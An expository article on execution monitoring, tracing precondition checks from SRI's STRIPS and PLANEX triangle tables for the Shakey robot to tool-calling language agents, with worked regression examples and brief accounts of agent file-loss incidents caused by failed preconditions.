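# Checking action preconditions during execution: from robot plan monitoring to language agents

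## Actions, preconditions and plans in robots and language agents

Execution monitoring means checking, while a robot or program carries out a plan, whether the next action is still possible and whether the remaining actions will still reach the goal. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built some of the earliest monitors around 1971, for a mobile robot that pushed boxes from room to room. The same problem has returned with language agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and operate business software. The people who build these agents usually lack the kind of written description that the SRI researchers had for every action their robot could plan with.

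### Preconditions and effects

Suppose a program has to gather some files into a new folder. It can move a file there only if the folder exists. The folder's existence is a precondition of the move, meaning a condition that must be true when an action starts for the action to work as intended. An effect is what the action should make true or false. After a move, the file should be in the new folder and no longer in the old one. The state is the set of relevant facts at a given moment, such as which folders exist and what they contain. The goal is the condition someone wants to be true at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that should achieve it. Here, the plan is to create the folder, which satisfies the precondition of every later move, and then move the files one by one.

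In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost all but one of his files when Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, carried out a plan of this kind. In Gupta's account, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises, the command that should have created the folder failed, but the assistant went on to move the files. When the destination does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the destination's name. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Because renaming is a valid operation, the first move gave little sign of trouble, but checking for the folder beforehand would have shown that it was missing.

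### The STRIPS format

For a program to make that check, someone has to tell it what to look for. An action model is a written description of an action's preconditions and effects that a program can reason with. The format that most later planners inherited comes from STRIPS, the planning program for SRI's robot, Shakey. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, gave every action a precondition formula, a delete list and an add list. Their action GOTHRU(d, r1, r2) takes the robot through door d, out of room r1 and into room r2:

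| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | INROOM(ROBOT, r1) ∧ CONNECTS(d, r1, r2) | The robot is in r1, and door d leads from r1 to r2 |
| Delete list | INROOM(ROBOT, $) | Strike out any statement about which room the robot is in |
| Add list | INROOM(ROBOT, r2) | Write in that the robot is in r2 |

STRIPS represents the state as a list of logical statements. It may apply GOTHRU only if it can prove the precondition from that list. It then removes the statements that match the delete list, where a dollar sign stands for any value, adds those in the add list, and leaves the rest unchanged. A related action, PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2), has the robot push object b through a door. It requires the robot and the object to be in the same room, and it updates the location of both.

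STRIPS can use these two actions to plan how to fetch a box. The robot is in room R1, BOX1 is in room R2, door D1 joins the rooms, and the goal is that some box is in R1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal. Nothing in the initial list puts a box in R1, so the program searches for an action whose add list would, and finds PUSHTHRU. Pushing BOX1 requires the robot to be in R2, where the box is. The robot is in R1, so the unmet precondition becomes a new subgoal. GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) would achieve it, and the precondition of that action already holds. The finished plan is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) followed by PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1).

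STRIPS checks preconditions literally. The initial list has D1 leading from R1 to R2, but the push requires D1 to lead from R2 to R1. STRIPS can prove this only because the researchers included a rule that doors work in both directions. Without that rule, the robot would have no plan, even though it is standing next to the box and an open door.

In *AI Planning* (1990), a review of the field's first three decades, Hendler, Tate and Drummond describe a test of whether a plan is correct, which they call temporal projection. The test starts in the initial state, checks the first action's precondition, applies the action's add and delete lists to get the next state, and repeats this for each remaining action. The plan is a solution if every precondition holds and the goal is true in the final state. PDDL, the language in which most planners now take their input, also describes actions by their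 preconditions and effects, and a program named VAL can run the test automatically, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

### Why a correct plan can fail

Projection only manipulates statements, so it shows that the plan works in the world as the list describes it, but the robot has to act in the real world. Munson (1971) based an early SRI paper on monitoring, *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, on this distinction between the external world and the robot's internal model of it. He argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

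A plan can fail because it starts from wrong beliefs. Fikes and colleagues warned that sensor data may be inaccurate, and software agents can also act on wrong information. Fortune (2026) reported that a small setup mistake on a new laptop led an AI agent to erase a live production system when it should only have removed duplicates. The deletion worked as intended, but the agent had the wrong information about which system was real and which was safe to delete.

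An action can also fail to produce its expected result on a particular occasion, even if its description is accurate in general. For a robot, mechanical tolerances are enough to cause this. Gupta's folder is a software example, because creating a folder normally produces one and that time it did not.

Outside changes can invalidate a plan while it is running. Hendler and colleagues describe an SRI film in which Charley Rosen, the founder of the institute's AI laboratory, moves Shakey's boxes while the robot is working. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give the example of an agent that checks a colleague's calendar early in a conversation and books the meeting much later, when the slot may no longer be free.

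Finally, the action model may contain errors. A model in which the move command always puts the file inside the named folder is wrong when that folder does not exist, and any plan built on the model has the same error. Careful modelling can reduce such errors but cannot remove them, because nobody can list every condition on which an everyday action depends. John McCarthy named this difficulty the qualification problem in 1977.

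These causes overlap. In Gupta's case, an action failed, the assistant then proceeded on a false belief about the folder, and the move command had an effect that a simple model of it would have omitted. *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field by Fritz (2005), adds a case in which the goal changes, so the plan leads to a result that nobody wants any more even though nothing in the world has gone wrong.

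### The monitoring loop

An execution monitor is the part of a system that compares what happens with what the plan requires, and decides whether to continue, repeat, repair or stop. Fikes and colleagues wanted their monitor, a program named PLANEX, to determine at every step whether the actions so far had produced the expected results, which part of the plan must still run to finish the task, and whether that part could run from the current state.

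Fritz describes execution monitoring as a loop. The action model predicts the state after an action. Observations rarely reveal the whole state, so the monitor has to estimate the rest and, where it can, infer what happened. If the observed state differs from the predicted one, the monitor checks whether this discrepancy affects the remaining plan. If it does, the system modifies the plan or makes a new one; otherwise, execution continues.

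In the box example, the model predicts that the robot is in R2 after the first action. If the camera shows it still in R1, the push cannot start, and the robot should try the door again. If the camera shows it in R2 beside a chair that isn't in the list, and the chair is out of the way, the discrepancy requires no response. If someone has meanwhile carried BOX1 into R1, the goal already holds and the robot can stop.

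Judging whether a discrepancy matters is the hard step. Fritz observes that toy problems in the planning literature model only the features that matter, so almost any discrepancy is a problem. Real settings are full of small measurement differences and unrelated events. A monitor that replanned at each of them would get little done, but the designer cannot delete those details from the model because some of them matter in some situations. Fritz found that, as of 2005, researchers had given this step very little attention.

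One way to avoid the judgement is to make a new plan after every action. Fikes and colleagues wrote that this would remove many of the problems of execution, but it required too much computation in 1972. Language agents now routinely do something close to it, since they choose each action after reading the result of the last. However, most of them cannot tell whether the chosen action's preconditions hold.

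### How a language agent acts

A language agent is a language model that acts by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning. The surrounding software, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes into input for the model.

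*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small research agent whose main loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the program prompts the model to choose a tool, runs that tool, and adds the request and the tool's output to a running record, which is sent to the model on the next pass. The tools list files, read a file, search for text and run the project's tests. The loop ends when the model outputs a request to finish, along with its proposed changes, or when the program reaches a fixed limit of passes.

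A tool call is one request to run a function, command or service with given arguments. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the call consists of the tool's name and the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a request for the weather in New York, which returns a few lines of text. If the tool cannot carry out the request, the result includes an error flag and a message, for instance that a departure date must be in the future. Such a message gives the agent a precondition of the call, but only after the agent has tried it.

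A tool call resembles GOTHRU with its doors and rooms filled in, but one difference is that a language agent often has no complete plan. A robot monitor tests the state against what the rest of the plan requires, which isn't possible when an agent picks one action at a time. Asking for a plan in advance is only a partial remedy, because agents often depart from it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models declare a plan and then act step by step. They counted a plan as followed if the run carried out its steps in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its plan in 68% of runs on WebArena, a set of web tasks, but in only 25% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Gemma-4-26B followed its plan in 12% of runs on the repairs. For plans longer than ten steps, no model followed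 more than a third on any benchmark.

None of those models is among the strongest now available. The counting rule also cannot distinguish drift from dropping a plan in response to what the agent finds on the way, which is sometimes the right choice. In either case, a monitor that relied on the declared plan would often check preconditions for steps the agent never takes.

Often there is no action model either. In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a tool definition can include a name, a title, a description, icons, schemas for the form of the input and output, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. It has no field for preconditions or for effects on the state, so these are described in prose, if at all. The protocol's guidance discusses a shopping-basket tool whose baskets expire after 24 hours without use, and recommends putting that fact in the description, where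 the model can see it. Ark's prompt also contains a precondition. The model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a line forbidding this. STRIPS would not apply an action whose precondition it could not prove, whereas a model may not follow a line in its prompt.

A schema catches some errors, such as a missing argument or a word where a number should be. Barke and Murali use the example of a shop's refund tool to show how little this covers. A refund call can fit the schema by naming a real order and a permissible amount, even though the customer has not returned the goods.

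The agent also sees the state only through tool output. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes this formally as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent acts on its history of observations and never on the underlying state. In the experiments in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the agent gets information about the environment only from tool descriptions and returned observations. Robots have partial views too, so the difference is one of degree. But STRIPS kept an explicit list of statements against which a program could test a precondition, whereas a language agent has a transcript, in which the relevant fact may be many steps old or absent. Barke and Murali point out, for example, that a prompt may instruct an agent to issue refunds when none of its tools reports whether the returned item has arrived.

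Unmet preconditions are common. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 120,801 actions by a coding agent and confirmed that 9,595 of them (about 8%) relied on a false assumption about the agent's surroundings, most often about a file path or the name of a piece of code. A short program can check these facts before the action runs. However, the researchers looked for candidates only among actions that had produced an error, so they would have missed a move command that silently renamed a file.

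*Prefix Executability* (2026) defines a tool call as executable when the tool is available, the arguments fit its schema, any earlier results it refers to exist and have the right type, and all explicit preconditions hold. Some preconditions are hard to make explicit or to check. A program can test whether a folder exists, but it can tell whether a customer has sent back a parcel only if someone has recorded it, and whether the owner of a database would mind losing it may not be written down anywhere. This leaves open which preconditions of an agent's actions people can write down and check, and what happens to the others.

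## Triangle tables and the first plan monitor

Shakey's first control software, which the SRI group finished in 1969, had no execution monitor. A simple program translated each plan into calls to the routines that moved the robot and never checked the results. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, wrote that even a sound long plan had almost no chance of working this way, because one small inaccuracy could ruin everything that followed.

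By 1971 the group had rewritten nearly all of the software and added PLANEX, a program that chose the robot's next action each time the last one ended. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, describe a layer of prewritten routines beneath PLANEX for actions such as going through a door. Each routine was a list of conditions, each paired with a response. The robot carried out the response to the first true condition and then started again at the top of the list, so it kept trying until it succeeded or reached an entry that reported failure. These routines corrected many small errors. PLANEX handled the others, so it needed a way to determine which of them mattered to the plan.

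Fikes and Nilsson (1993) describe the solution in *STRIPS, a retrospective*. PLANEX works out a small set of statements from the plan, tests those, and ignores the rest of the state.

### Kernels

That set, called a kernel, contains the conditions that must hold before a given step for the rest of the plan to run and reach the goal. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, computed kernels from information that STRIPS already produces. Each time STRIPS proves a precondition or the goal, it uses only a few statements from its list and records which ones.

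A plan with n actions has n + 1 kernels. The last kernel contains the statements that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel contains the statements that prove its action's precondition, plus whatever the next kernel needs that the action does not supply. If G stands for the statements that prove the goal, Pᵢ for those that prove the precondition of action i, and Aᵢ for the add list of action i, then:

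Kₙ₊₁ = G

Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ), for i = n, n − 1, …, 1

The formula does not include the delete lists. STRIPS has already proved each action's preconditions in the state it predicts for that step, so no action in the plan deletes a statement that a later step relies on.

In the box-fetching plan, the robot goes from R1 through door D1 into R2 and pushes BOX1 back. STRIPS proves the goal, that some box is in R1, from BOX(BOX1) and INROOM(BOX1, R1), which make up K₃. Of these, the push adds only INROOM(BOX1, R1), so K₂ must include BOX(BOX1). Fikes's formula also adds the push's preconditions to K₂: the robot and the box are in R2, D1 connects R1 and R2, and doors work in both directions. Going through the door puts the robot in R2, so K₁ leaves out that condition and instead requires the robot to be in R1.

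If a kernel is true, the remaining actions will reach the goal, provided they work as described. If K₂ is true, for example, the push can run, because K₂ contains everything it requires. Every statement in K₃ is then true, because the push either made it true or left it true. In a longer plan, the same argument leads from K₃ to K₄ and so on to the goal. Fritz notes that a kernel is exactly the regression of the goal through the remaining actions, meaning what must be true before them for the goal to hold after them.

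### Building the table

BOX(BOX1) belongs to all three kernels. Longer plans repeat many statements in this way, and PLANEX would waste time proving each one again for every kernel that contains it. Fikes therefore merged the kernels into one triangular array, which the group later called a triangle table. Munson had suggested trying a tabular format.

The table has a row for each action's preconditions and a final row for the goal's conditions. Its columns show where each statement comes from. Column 0 holds statements that were true at the start, column 1 holds those the first action adds, and so on.

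For the box plan, GOTHRU needs the robot to be in R1 and D1 to lead from there to R2. Both were true at the start, so they go into row 1, column 0. PUSHTHRU needs the box in R2, the door and the two-way rule, which were also true at the start and go into row 2, column 0. It also needs the robot in R2, which GOTHRU makes true, so that statement goes into row 2, column 1. Row 3 holds the goal. BOX(BOX1) was true at the start, so it goes into column 0. GOTHRU adds nothing that the goal needs, so column 1 stays empty. PUSHTHRU adds the goal's other statement, INROOM(BOX1, R1), which goes into column 2.

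| | Column 0: true at the start | Column 1: added by GOTHRU | Column 2: added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1:** needed by GOTHRU | INROOM(ROBOT, R1); CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | | |
| **Row 2:** needed by PUSHTHRU | INROOM(BOX1, R2); CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2); doors work both ways | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | |
| **Row 3:** needed by the goal | BOX(BOX1) | (nothing) | INROOM(BOX1, R1) |

The upper right is always empty, because no action can use what a later action supplies.

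Each kernel is a rectangle in the lower left of the table. Kernel i covers row i and every row below it, from column 0 to column i − 1. K₂ is therefore rows 2 and 3 of columns 0 and 1, which gives the same five statements as the formula. K₃ is the whole bottom row, and K₁ is all of column 0. The rows from i down contain the conditions that the rest of the plan needs, and the columns to the left of column i contain the conditions that should already hold. The kernel therefore contains the conditions that the rest of the plan needs but will not produce.

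The 1972 table of Fikes and colleagues also keeps effects that this plan never uses, such as the robot's return to R1 when it pushes the box there. STRIPS could reuse all or part of a stored plan in a later task, where such an effect might matter. Asterisks mark the statements that the current plan depends on, and PLANEX tests only those.

### Choosing the next action

The obvious way to use kernels is to test the next one after every action, continue if it is true and replan if it is false. Fikes and Nilsson rejected this method for two reasons. The robot would carry out steps that a lucky accident had made unnecessary, and it would call the planner when it only had to repeat a step. PLANEX instead tests the kernels from the last to the first:

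- If the last kernel is true, the goal holds and PLANEX stops.
- Otherwise it finds the highest-numbered true kernel, runs the action that follows it, and then tests again from the last kernel.
- If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

For the box plan, this produces the following responses after the robot has tried to go through the door:

| Situation | Highest true kernel | Response |
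|---|---|---|
| The robot is still in R1 | K₁ | Go through the door again |
| The robot is in R2, next to an unexpected chair | K₂ | Push the box |
| Someone has carried BOX1 into R1 | K₃ | Stop |
| Someone has carried BOX1 into another room, R3 | None | Replan |

No kernel mentions the chair, so PLANEX ignores it without having to judge whether chairs matter.

Fikes and colleagues call this rule optimistic because it first checks whether the job is already finished. The rule has the useful side effect of letting PLANEX skip pointless detours, which STRIPS sometimes included in a plan, where one action exactly undid another. The state before the detour is the same as the state after it, so the kernel that follows the detour is already true before either action is taken.

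Testing a statement meant running a theorem prover to search for a proof, which could take a lot of computing time. The table lets PLANEX test each cell at most once per scan. PLANEX starts at the left of the bottom row and works rightwards and upwards through the kernel it is testing. When a cell is false, it rules out every kernel that contains that cell and moves to the highest remaining kernel, keeping its earlier results.

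At the start of the box plan, for example, PLANEX proves BOX(BOX1) and then fails to prove that the box is in R1, which rules out K₃. K₂ also contains BOX(BOX1), but PLANEX doesn't prove it again and goes straight to row 2, where it finds that the robot is not in R2. That leaves only K₁ and row 1. PLANEX has proved BOX(BOX1) once instead of three times. The door statement appears twice in column 0, and Fikes noted that an editing routine could remove such duplicates. The upper copy is unnecessary because any kernel that includes it also includes the lower one.

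Fikes and colleagues conjectured that no other method that always finds the highest true kernel examines fewer cells on average, but they had no proof. After Shakey, *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) proposed the tables as the basis of a general language for programming robots. According to Fikes and Nilsson, some later planners write the kernel tests into the plan as conditions, so that running the plan also monitors it.

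### The three-box example

Fikes illustrated PLANEX with a task where the robot must push three boxes together. He called it an anticipated scenario, so it describes how the program was meant to behave rather than an actual run.

The robot is in room R1 with boxes B1 and B2. Box B3 is in room R2, on the other side of door D1. The robot's list of statements contains three mistakes. It gives the wrong position for B1, which is already next to B2. It omits box B5, which is in the way. It lists D1 as open when it is closed.

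STRIPS produces a plan with six actions. GOTO moves the robot next to a box, PUSHTO pushes one box up to another, GOADJRM takes the robot into an adjacent room, and PUSHADJRM pushes a box into an adjacent room. The table below condenses Fikes's triangle table, leaving out routine statements, such as that B1 is an object. The number after a statement shows which action supplies it.

| Row | Needed by | True at the start, according to the list | Supplied by an earlier action |
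|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GOTO(B1) | Robot and B1 in R1 | |
| 2 | PUSHTO(B1, B2) | B1 and B2 in R1; B1 pushable | Robot next to B1 (1) |
| 3 | GOADJRM(R2) | Robot in R1; D1 open and leading to R2 | |
| 4 | GOTO(B3) | B3 in R2 | Robot in R2 (3) |
| 5 | PUSHADJRM(B3, R1) | D1 open and leading to R1; B3 pushable | Robot in R2 (3); robot next to B3 (4) |
| 6 | PUSHTO(B3, B2) | B2 in R1; B3 pushable | B3 in R1 (5); robot next to B3 (5) |
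| 7 | Goal | | B1 next to B2 (2); B2 next to B3 (6) |

**The bump.** PLANEX starts with the bottom row and cannot prove that B1 is next to B2, because the list has B1 in the wrong place. Kernels K₃ to K₇ all contain that statement, so this one failed proof rules out five of the seven kernels. K₂ also fails because the robot is not next to B1. K₁ is true, so PLANEX runs GOTO(B1).

On the way, the robot bumps into B5. The GOTO routine backs the robot off, takes a picture, adds the new box to the list and returns control to PLANEX. None of the statements in the table has changed, so K₁ is again the highest true kernel and PLANEX runs GOTO(B1) a second time. (In the system that Raphael described a year later, the navigation routine could steer around a newly discovered object without involving PLANEX at all.)

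The second route avoids B5. The robot arrives where B1 should be but touches nothing, so GOTO takes another picture and corrects B1's position in the list. PLANEX can now prove that B1 is next to B2, which was the only purpose of the first push, so it skips that push.

It scans the table again. B2 is not next to B3, which rules out K₇. B3 is not in R1, which rules out K₆. The robot is not in R2, which rules out K₅ and K₄. K₃ is true, so PLANEX skips PUSHTO(B1, B2) and runs GOADJRM(R2).

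The robot reaches door D1 and finds it closed, and the routine corrects the list. Row 5 requires D1 to be open, and every kernel from K₁ to K₅ includes that requirement. K₆ and K₇ are still false because B3 has not moved. No kernel is true, so PLANEX calls STRIPS.

PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, because reaching any of them would put the robot back on the original plan. STRIPS finds a five-action plan that makes K₆ true. The robot goes through a third room, R3, into R2, walks up to B3, pushes it into R3 and then pushes it into R1. PLANEX builds a separate table for this detour and carries it out. It then returns to the original table, where the only false statement is that B2 is next to B3. It runs PUSHTO(B3, B2), finds the bottom row true and stops.

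PLANEX ran only three of the six original actions, and only the last of those three had its intended effect. The robot still completed the task with one call to the planner, but it was also lucky. PLANEX had no deliberate check for whether the first two boxes were touching, and this was detected only because the robot went looking for B1 and missed.

### Substituting one door or box for another

The 1971 table contains particular doors, rooms and boxes. The version of PLANEX that Fikes and colleagues describe uses a generalised plan. To make one, STRIPS replaces each occurrence of a constant in column 0 with a new variable. It then repeats its original proofs with these variables and makes two variables equal only where a proof requires it. The box plan becomes GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2) followed by PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3). The room the robot enters must still be the room that contains the box, but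 the robot no longer has to start in the room where the box will end up.

Before running the plan, PLANEX fills in the constants that the proof of the goal depends on, here BOX1 and R1, and leaves the other variables open. Suppose the robot then ends up in R3, which door D2 joins to R2. Under the original table, no kernel is true, because the robot is in neither R1 nor R2. The generalised K₁ only requires the robot to be in some room with a door to the room that contains the box. R3 and D2 satisfy this, so PLANEX sends the robot through D2 and the plan continues. When PLANEX chooses a value for a variable in one cell, it uses that value throughout the table, but it can go back and try another if the first fails.

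Raphael, Duda and colleagues explain in *Research and Applications* that this kind of replanning succeeds only when the new solution has the same form as the original plan or the end of it. If someone moved BOX1 to R3, the robot would have to push it through two doors, but the original plan has only one push, and a different choice of variables can't add a second.

Fikes and colleagues introduce the idea with an imaginary scenario, as Shakey could not close windows. A robot plans to push BOX1 under a window, climb on it and close the window. It finds another box already there, and PLANEX uses that box instead. The program they built was less flexible in the box-fetching plan, where it keeps BOX1 fixed even though any box would satisfy the goal. The researchers wanted to avoid the complication of leaving the choice of box open.

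If someone put a different box in R1, the goal would be true but K₃ would still be false, so the robot would go on fetching BOX1. This happens because a kernel contains the statements from one particular proof, and Raphael and colleagues acknowledge that other proofs may exist. A true kernel shows that the plan can succeed, but the plan may also succeed when the kernel is false.

The group tested substitution on the real robot, in a laboratory with seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes about two feet high. Raphael and colleagues describe the experiment while it was still being prepared. Someone would type an English instruction to block a certain door with BOX2, and STRIPS would produce a five-action plan that took the robot through a middle room to the room with the boxes. The experimenters would then put an unlisted box in front of the door out of the middle room. Shakey's vision routine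 would locate the box, name it BOX3 and record the door as blocked. PLANEX would then find another instance of the same five-action plan, starting from the middle room and going around through a fourth room. This route happened to bring the robot in through the door it was supposed to block.

Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, confirms that the group later carried out and filmed the planned experiments, and Fikes and colleagues report that Shakey made the detour. They do not give the number of attempts or failures, so the experiment shows that substitution worked on a physical robot, but not how often. Without stored plans to draw on, STRIPS took 3 to 14 minutes to plan and generalise solutions of four to seven actions, so each call to STRIPS that PLANEX avoided could save minutes of planning.

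### What the guarantee assumes

According to Fikes, if the statements in a kernel are true in the robot's environment and actions have the effects given in their descriptions, the remaining actions can run and will complete the task.

The first condition is unreliable because PLANEX tests statements only against the list, never against the environment. Raphael explains that each low-level routine had to update the list whenever it changed something, and higher-level programs then relied on the list being correct. In the case of the closed door, K₃ was true according to the list but false in the building, so PLANEX started an action that could not succeed. The robot noticed the door when it got there, so the only harm was a wasted trip.

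Shakey's designers did allow for one kind of wrong belief, an error in the robot's position. The list included an estimate of this error, which grew with every movement. When the estimate became too large, a vision routine photographed a landmark, such as the edge of a door frame, and corrected the position. PLANEX had no such safeguard for the statements in its kernels. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that it treated sensor readings as correct, without allowing for sensor errors that could make a statement appear false. It also did not gather more data when it could not tell whether a statement was true.

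The same gap would have mattered in Gupta's case. The kernel before the first file move would have included the folder's existence. But if a program had added the folder to the list after the command ran, without checking that it was there, the kernel would have counted as true and the moves would have gone ahead.

Even when both conditions hold, the remaining plan may not be a good one, because a new plan might be shorter after an unexpected event. Fikes and Nilsson accepted this to avoid the work of replanning.

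### Endless repetition

When the second condition fails, PLANEX can get stuck. Fritz points out that PLANEX may repeat an action forever if the action never produces an effect listed in its description.

Suppose a raised sill in the doorway of D1 always stops the robot's wheels, but the robot can't detect the sill. After each attempt, the robot is still in R1, so K₁ is true, K₂ and K₃ are false, and PLANEX runs GOTHRU again. It bases this choice only on the current list of statements, not on how often it has already tried. According to Raphael, PLANEX could call STRIPS or ask a person at the teletype for help when it detected that a plan wasn't working. But it detects this only when no kernel is true, and here K₁ stays true after every failure.

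The repeated GOTO(B1) in the three-box example comes close to this trap, because the bump left every statement in the table unchanged. The second attempt went differently only because the routine had added B5 to the list and could plan a route around it. If the failure had produced no new information, PLANEX would have given the same command again with the same result.

Calling STRIPS would not help either, because it would plan with the same faulty description and could easily choose the same action. Someone has to change the description or the action itself. Fikes and colleagues recognised this in 1972 and listed three repairs for an action that consistently fails to produce an effect: remove the effect from the add list, restrict the precondition to cases where the effect occurs, or rewrite the routine to match its description. They had no algorithm for any of these. A limit on the number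 of attempts would end the loop, but it would not show which repair is right, or whether the door was only stuck that day and the description needs no repair.

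## Telling harmful differences from harmless ones

PLANEX could ignore an unexpected chair because none of its kernels mentioned chairs. Many monitors lack this filter and treat any difference between the predicted and observed states as a failure. A recent example is the plan executor in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), where a coding agent plays the games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The agent writes a program that simulates the game and uses it to plan. The executor runs each plan in both the simulation and the real game, compares the two screens after every move, and stops as soon as they differ.

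Stopping at every difference suits this task because the agent is still working out the rules of the game, and any mismatch points to a mistake in its simulation. A robot in a busy office would get little done this way. Fritz and McIlraith (2007) motivate *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* with robot soccer, where a robot observes the field about ten times a second and must decide each time whether to replan. They also cite a proof by Nebel and Koehler that repairing an old plan is as hard as making a new one in the worst case. A monitor therefore saves a lot of work if it can recognise that a plan needs no change.

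Some monitors check only a few chosen effects of each action. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that carries out plans by running Python code. After each action, the system runs a short test, such as checking that reading a file produced a table of data, and replans if the test fails. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), designers list each action's most important effects, and the monitor compares only those with the observed state.

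Both systems would ignore the chair. But the designer fixes each test in advance, and how much an effect matters depends on the plan. Creating a folder matters if the next step moves files there, and may not matter otherwise. Tests of the latest action's effects also miss outside changes, such as a colleague deleting a folder that the agent created ten steps earlier. The alternative is to check whether the rest of the plan would still work from the observed state.

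### Syntactic and semantic checks

A syntactic check tests only form or a literal match, such as whether two screens are identical. A semantic check uses what actions and objects mean for the task to judge, for example, whether a discrepancy would make the plan fail. The terms are common, but authors distinguish them differently.

Barke and Murali separate the form of a tool call from the state in which an agent makes it. They call a requirement semantic if it depends on earlier events, such as the customer's agreement to an exchange. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the prompt for a language model that reviews another model's proposed actions. The reviewer must approve a repeated action if it corrects a syntax error in the first attempt, such as an unexpected argument. It may reject a repeated action only if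 the earlier attempt failed for a reason in the domain, such as an unmet precondition.

*Semantic Knowledge-Based Execution Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti, 2007) distinguishes ordinary monitoring, which compares predicted and sensed states, from semantic monitoring, which also uses background knowledge. Testing a listed precondition, such as whether a folder exists, would be ordinary monitoring by this standard but semantic by Barke and Murali's, because the test concerns the state.

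Monitors usually determine whether a discrepancy defeats a plan by regression, which computes what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it. Regression serves a semantic purpose, but Fritz and McIlraith call it "a purely syntactic operation". It rewrites formulas according to the action model without examining the world. The people who write the model and the goal determine what matters. If they forget to specify that a move requires an existing folder, the rewritten formula will not mention the folder, and the monitor will treat its absence as harmless.

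### Regressing a goal through two actions

For a set of statements ψ that should hold after action a, the STRIPS rule is:

R[ψ, a] = (ψ − ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a), if a deletes nothing in ψ

R[ψ, a] = false, if a deletes something in ψ

ADD(a) is the action's add list and PRE(a) is its precondition. An action "deletes" a statement if it removes the statement without adding it back. The first case is the kernel formula for a single step. The second case, for deletions, lets the rule work on a plan that nobody has yet shown to be correct.

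Planning researchers sometimes also require that an action add at least one of the conditions being regressed through it, as Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) do in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression*. This makes sense when searching for useful actions, but a monitor has to regress conditions through every action in the plan it receives, including useless ones.

Consider a two-step plan that creates a folder called NEW and moves file A there from folder OLD. The goal is IN(A, NEW).

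| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAKE(NEW) | FREE(NEW): nothing has that name yet | EXISTS(NEW) | FREE(NEW) |
| MOVE(A, OLD, NEW) | IN(A, OLD); EXISTS(NEW) | IN(A, NEW) | IN(A, OLD) |

Regression starts with the last action. MOVE supplies the only statement in the goal, so nothing of the goal remains, and the rule adds the two preconditions of MOVE:

G₂ = {IN(A, OLD), EXISTS(NEW)}

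MAKE supplies EXISTS(NEW) but has no effect on the file's location. The rule therefore keeps IN(A, OLD) and adds the precondition of MAKE:

G₁ = {IN(A, OLD), FREE(NEW)}

The plan will work from the start if G₁ is true, and from its second step if G₂ is true. If the goal also required the original file to stay in OLD, the result would be false, because MOVE deletes IN(A, OLD). No starting state would then let the plan succeed, and someone would have to replace the move with a copy.

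The next table shows how three kinds of monitor would respond after the agent tries to create the folder. The literal monitor compares whole states, and the effect monitor tests only whether NEW exists.

| Observed state | Literal monitor | Effect monitor | Monitor using G₁ and G₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEW exists; an unrelated file has appeared in OLD | Replan | Continue | Move A |
| NEW does not exist | Replan | Replan | Create NEW again |
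| NEW exists; someone has deleted A | Replan | Continue | Replan |
| NEW exists; someone has already moved A into it | Replan | Continue | Stop, since the goal holds |

### Continuing exactly the valid plans

A plan can run to the end without achieving its goal. Under the textbook definitions in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), such a plan is executable but not valid, because a valid plan must also satisfy the goal in its final state.

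Fritz and McIlraith define plan validity in the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is a history of actions from some starting point. The plan α = [α₁, …, αₘ] is valid in situation S if

D ⊨ G(do(α, S)) ∧ Poss(α, S)

D is the action theory, which contains the preconditions and effects of all actions, and ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows logically from D. G is the goal formula, and do(α, S) is the situation after the whole plan has run. Poss(α, S) means that each action in the plan is possible when its turn comes.

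Before execution, a program attaches a condition to each step, which gives an annotated plan:

(G₁, α₁), (G₂, α₂), …, (Gₘ, αₘ)

Each Gᵢ comes from regressing the goal and the preconditions of the remaining actions through αᵢ to αₘ. In the folder example, these are the two sets worked out above. Before each action, the monitor gets an estimate of the current situation, S*, and uses the Gᵢ as PLANEX uses its kernels. It stops if the goal follows from D in S*. Otherwise it tests the conditions from Gₘ down to G₁, executes αᵢ for the first Gᵢ that holds, and replans if none does.

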